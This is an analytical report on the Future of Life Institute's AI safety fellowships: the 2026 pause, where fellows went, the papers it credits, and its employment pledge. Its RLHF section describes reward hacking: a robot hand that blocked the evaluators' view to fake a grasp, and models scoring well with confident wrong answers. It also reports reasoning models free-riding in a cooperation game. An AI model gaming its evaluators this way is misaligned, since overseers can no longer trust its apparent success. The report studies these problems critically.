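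The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* page describes a dissertation on how the United States, China and other countries use AI to seek status and legitimacy at home and abroad. It will compare countries at different levels of an emerging AI hierarchy, drawing on constructivism, a school of international relations that explains what states want partly through shared ideas and identities.

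This is directly relevant to FLI's worry about a race. If governments build advanced AI partly to look like great powers, an agreement that dealt only with military advantage would not address one of their motives. The project lasts two and a half years, until April 2028, so FLI may pay for only half of the five years it offers.

### The pause in autumn 2026

FLI closed its last PhD rounds, both technical and US-China, on 21 November 2025 and its last postdoctoral round on 5 January 2026. It then announced on its *Fellowships* page that it would take no applications for any of the three programmes in autumn 2026, saying it wanted "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future".

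FLI does not say what prompted the reassessment. It praises the fellows in the same notice and does not mention a shortage of money. That would be a surprising reason, because the five fellows in the class of 2026 will cost at most $1.25 million over five years before tuition, while FLI made $26.7 million in grants in 2025. FLI has set no date for reopening applications and advises prospective applicants "to plan accordingly".

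## What the programme has done for academic AI safety

When it announced the pause, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact". FLI can point to some success in bringing more researchers into the field, paying for better research, giving the subject standing in universities, and connecting people who would otherwise work alone, though much of this might have happened without its money.

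### More researchers

The nine fellows in the class of 2022 have had the longest to build careers, and recent jobs are known for six of them.

| Latest known position | Class of 2022 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | Casper (Harvard), Jin (Toronto) | 2 |
| AI company | Jones and Treutlein (Anthropic), Jenner (Google DeepMind), Pan (xAI) | 4 |
| Unknown | Anwar, Chen, Stiennon | 3 |

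Casper finished his PhD at MIT and did a residency at the UK AI Security Institute before becoming an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper* page. Jin has her own lab at Toronto.

The four at companies all seem to work on safety. Jenner joined DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner* profile. Treutlein has worked on "alignment stress-testing" at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* profile. Pan writes on his undated web page that he works on safety at xAI while finishing his PhD. Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) page gives Jones's employer but not his team. But dblp's *Erik Jones* bibliography lists two papers from 2026, one on drawing harmful abilities out of language models and one on testing their character.

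Most of these people would probably have worked on AI safety anyway. Five of the nine also had Open Philanthropy's backing, and several had already done related work. Jenner had studied reward learning at CHAI, and Casper had also worked with CHAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* and *Stephen Casper* profiles. Treutlein had trained with MATS before starting his doctorate. Jones was already a Berkeley PhD student trying to make machine learning more predictable, according to the institute's *Erik Jones* profile.

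FLI may still have changed how they worked. A student with a fellowship depends less on teaching or an adviser's grants, which gives them more freedom to choose a topic. Casper still had Buterin funding in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) page. FLI also helped other students indirectly. It paid half the cost of five fellows, which left Open Philanthropy with enough money for two and a half fellowships to spend on other people.

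The programme could probably have been larger. A Community member who helped review PhD applications around 2023 found most of them outstanding and concluded that FLI could expand without lowering its standards. FLI's classes in those years were small, so it must have turned good people away. But the reviewer also noticed that most applications came from a handful of universities. Outstanding students at leading universities are the most likely to find other funding, so FLI might have added more researchers to the field by looking for applicants elsewhere.

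### Better research

FLI credits 15 papers to its PhD fellowships. Eleven come from Jin's laboratory, three from Casper (one of them with Anwar and Chen) and one from Duan. The list is a poor measure of what FLI's money achieved. Some papers, such as one on how countries moderate online content, have no obvious link to extinction. FLI also omits fellows' work that is closer to its aims, including Pan's paper on training language models to describe the internal activity of other models in plain language. That paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, according to ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* page.

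#### The limits of human feedback

The paper that Casper, Chen and Anwar worked on together is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 this was the main method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, and developers had used it on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two replies. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations. Finally, they adjust the original model to maximise

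E[r̂(x) + λ(x)],

where r̂(x) is the reward model's score for an output x, and λ(x) is a correction that typically discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The paper is a survey with no new experiments. Its main contribution is to sort known problems into those that better methods could solve within RLHF and those that require a different approach. The solvable problems include tired or careless evaluators. They also include the case of a robot hand that learned to move between the object and the evaluators' viewpoint, because the evaluators saw only a flat image and could not tell that it had failed to grasp anything.

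The harder problems arise because RLHF rewards what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. In one experiment the survey cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A model that gives confident, wrong answers can therefore score higher than one that admits uncertainty. More careful evaluators would help, but the gap between what people approve of and what is good is likely to widen as models surpass the people judging them. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should combine RLHF with other safeguards and disclose how they choose evaluators and test their reward models. They also acknowledge that their dividing line is "soft".

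Developers have since relied more on AI systems to provide the feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), later updated with work from 2024, describes this as successful for fine-tuning language models. Casper and colleagues, who had already examined early versions, pointed to three experiments in which AI and human judgements differed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They argued that AI feedback could not be a complete solution because someone would first have to ensure that the AI giving it was aligned. That objection still applies no matter how cheap or accurate the feedback becomes.

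The survey was useful, but FLI deserves only modest credit for it. Casper was one of two lead writers, and Anwar and Chen were among 25 other contributors. The acknowledgements list safety groups at Harvard and MIT but not FLI.

#### Reasoning models that stop cooperating

One of the papers from Jin's laboratory tests whether AI agents will pay to sustain cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which each player does best by letting the others pay. In every round each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent's payoff was

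(20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ (number in the group).

If all seven agents joined the same group, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent who gave it up.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with no means of enforcement and one whose members received 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each cost one token, with a reward giving the recipient one token and a punishment taking away three. In the second group, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts set no goal, and the agents could not talk to each other.

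| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
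| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every traditional model contributed more than every reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Human players in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design gave 18.3 tokens on average and enforced cooperation mainly by punishment, whereas all the models used rewards more. The researchers sorted the agents' stated reasons and found game theory and free-riding much more often among agents whose cooperation collapsed than among those that kept cooperating.

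The title is stronger than the experiment can support. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself made the models less cooperative. However, the high-effort version also had the most free riders of the three, and the researchers could afford only one run of it. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in how the company trained them might explain the result. The team ran its tests in early 2025, so the models are also old by now. The narrower finding, that better reasoning did not bring cooperation with it, is still useful and bears on Conitzer's worry about AI agents that each pursue their own objectives.

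FLI's part in this paper is even harder to see, because the acknowledgements list eight funders, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not FLI. Although FLI paid for part of Jin's training, much of her laboratory's later work had other funders.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits only one paper to anyone outside the class of 2022, a survey that Duan helped write in 2023. FLI writes "No results to show yet" on its postdoctoral page, four years after it chose its first postdoc.

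### Standing in universities

The Community member who reviewed applications thinks FLI's public list improves AI safety's reputation by showing that academics consider the problem important and tractable. The reviewer also thinks the fellowships make the academic route into the field more visible. Both claims are plausible, though they come from someone inside the programme. Casper and Jin have won posts at leading universities, where they can supervise their own students.

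FLI's influence is hard to separate from everything else that happened after 2021. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio probably did more for the subject's standing by turning to AI risk than any fellowship did, and he attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT. Academic interest would very likely have grown without FLI, though perhaps with fewer obvious places for students to start.

Some people think academic respectability is the wrong goal. One critic of the fellowship rules objects that FLI funds only people who have a PhD place and an adviser willing to support their work. The critic argues that nobody has yet found a promising approach to the core problems of alignment, so no journal, conference or professor is equipped to recognise one. The critic also says the rules tempt professors to exaggerate their enthusiasm, because a sympathetic letter brings them a free student. The critic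 knew a dozen or so of the professors on FLI's list at least slightly, and guessed that perhaps one or two of them would really welcome a student doing exploratory work.

Defenders of the PhD answer that advisers have good reasons to help, since professors gain when their students publish and find jobs, but publishing in established venues is the pressure the critic wants students to escape. A better reply is that young researchers with a stipend and no supervisor may get no useful criticism, and a funder would still need some way to tell an original idea from a bad one. FLI also requires the support of only one adviser, not the approval of a whole discipline, and its first postdoc worked on the abstract subject of agent foundations.

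The critic is right about research that a student can't yet specify as a project. That student will struggle to win a Buterin Fellowship, and a funder that wants such work should pay for it separately. But the objection hardly applies to projects like the human feedback survey, which other academics could judge well.

### Connections between researchers

The same Community member recalls that before FLI published its list, people relied on spreadsheets that were hard to find and did not show whether the academics on them wanted to be known for safety work. Through the Community, the member met Victor Veitch, another researcher, and they applied together for postdoctoral grants. The member later postponed the plan, so even in this favourable example, the introduction had not yet produced any research.

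Fellows have written papers together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed on Mila's *Alan Chan* page, has 42 authors, including Anwar, Jenner, Casper, Pan and Lubana. But academic AI safety is a small field, and these people could easily have met through their advisers rather than through the programme. Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, both Community members, advised the human feedback survey, and Hadfield-Menell was Casper's supervisor. The list is most likely to help people who lack such advisers and live far from the main centres.

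### The employment pledge

Under its current terms, FLI requires everyone who accepts a Buterin Fellowship to promise that, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship, they will give half their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. The promise covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

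FLI gives no start date for the pledge. The autumn 2022 terms that Chen and Jin quote do not include a pledge, and the current wording cannot predate 2023, when Musk founded xAI. It appears in the terms for the rounds that closed in November 2025 and January 2026. Because FLI asks people to agree to the pledge when they accept an award, it almost certainly does not bind those who accepted before FLI introduced it, unless they signed something separately. FLI has not addressed this, although it matters to at least four people in the first class.

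Fellows seem to have said little about the pledge in public. Casper says on his Harvard page that he "never has and never will work for big tech", but he does not mention FLI's rule. Pan thanks FLI for his fellowship in the same paragraph where he announces his job at xAI.

FLI's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Its argument seems to run as follows:

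1. Moving from a fellowship to one of these companies is net negative for humanity, even if the fellow joins a safety team.
2. The prospect of a well-paid job there gives researchers a financial conflict of interest.
3. Having to give away half the pay reduces that conflict.

#### Does safety work inside a company do harm?

FLI asserts the first premise without defending it on the fellowship pages. The usual case against it is that the companies hold the most capable models and decide on their release, and that since someone will fill each safety job, it may as well be a person who takes extinction seriously. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who reason that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them.

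Benton himself left for METR, an independent evaluator. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public needs outsiders who can see what is happening. Bengio went further in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he urged safety-minded employees to resign, arguing that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also pointed to alternatives such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave, but he is unlikely to have founded LawZero if he didn't believe his own argument.

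Both men make a good case that many safety researchers would do more good elsewhere. FLI's claim goes further, because a job can do some good even if another would do more. Bengio grants that there are "real reasons to continue", including access to information and resources that the public lacks. For FLI to be right, safety staff would have to do active harm, perhaps by making dangerous models easier to sell or by improving the company's reputation. That could be true of some jobs but is much less likely to be true of all of them, and a researcher who finds a serious flaw before release may well do more good than harm.

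The condition about regulation has also become harder to apply. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown that September, and Bengio writes that the companies are asking for regulation. FLI could reply that speeches take little commitment and that asking for rules is different from pushing for strong, binding ones. But its pledge lists the companies by name and has no criteria for removing one.

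#### Is there a conflict of interest, and does the pledge reduce it?

The prospect of a large salary probably has some effect on students. Someone hoping to work at Anthropic might avoid criticising it, or choose a topic that its managers find useful. But the conflict of interest does not silence everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his concerns. Casper, Chen and Anwar criticised the industry's central training method while they were still students. Silence is not the only problem, though, as Coxon also described a mood of resignation among people who thought disaster quite possible and carried on working.

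Money may not be the main source of bias. Bengio admits that he played down the dangers of AI for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and FLI's pledge doesn't address that kind of bias.

It does reduce the financial attraction. If a company offered a former fellow $400,000 a year, the fellow would keep $200,000 before tax after giving away half, still five times the PhD stipend. The job would remain tempting, but a university or non-profit could compete more easily.

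The two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job. FLI does not specify when the donations end, so on a literal reading they last as long as the job does. A fellow could avoid them by working elsewhere for two years first. It is also unclear what happens if a fellow joins a company before completing the fellowship, as Pan did.

The pledge may also put off good applicants. Fellows only have to confirm that they are aware of FLI's view of the companies, not that they agree with it. But students who think they could do useful safety work at DeepMind have a reason to look for another funder, which would leave FLI with a group more inclined to share its politics. Of the six fellows from the class of 2022 who can be traced, four went to companies on FLI's list. Under the present terms, some of them might have chosen other jobs or never applied.
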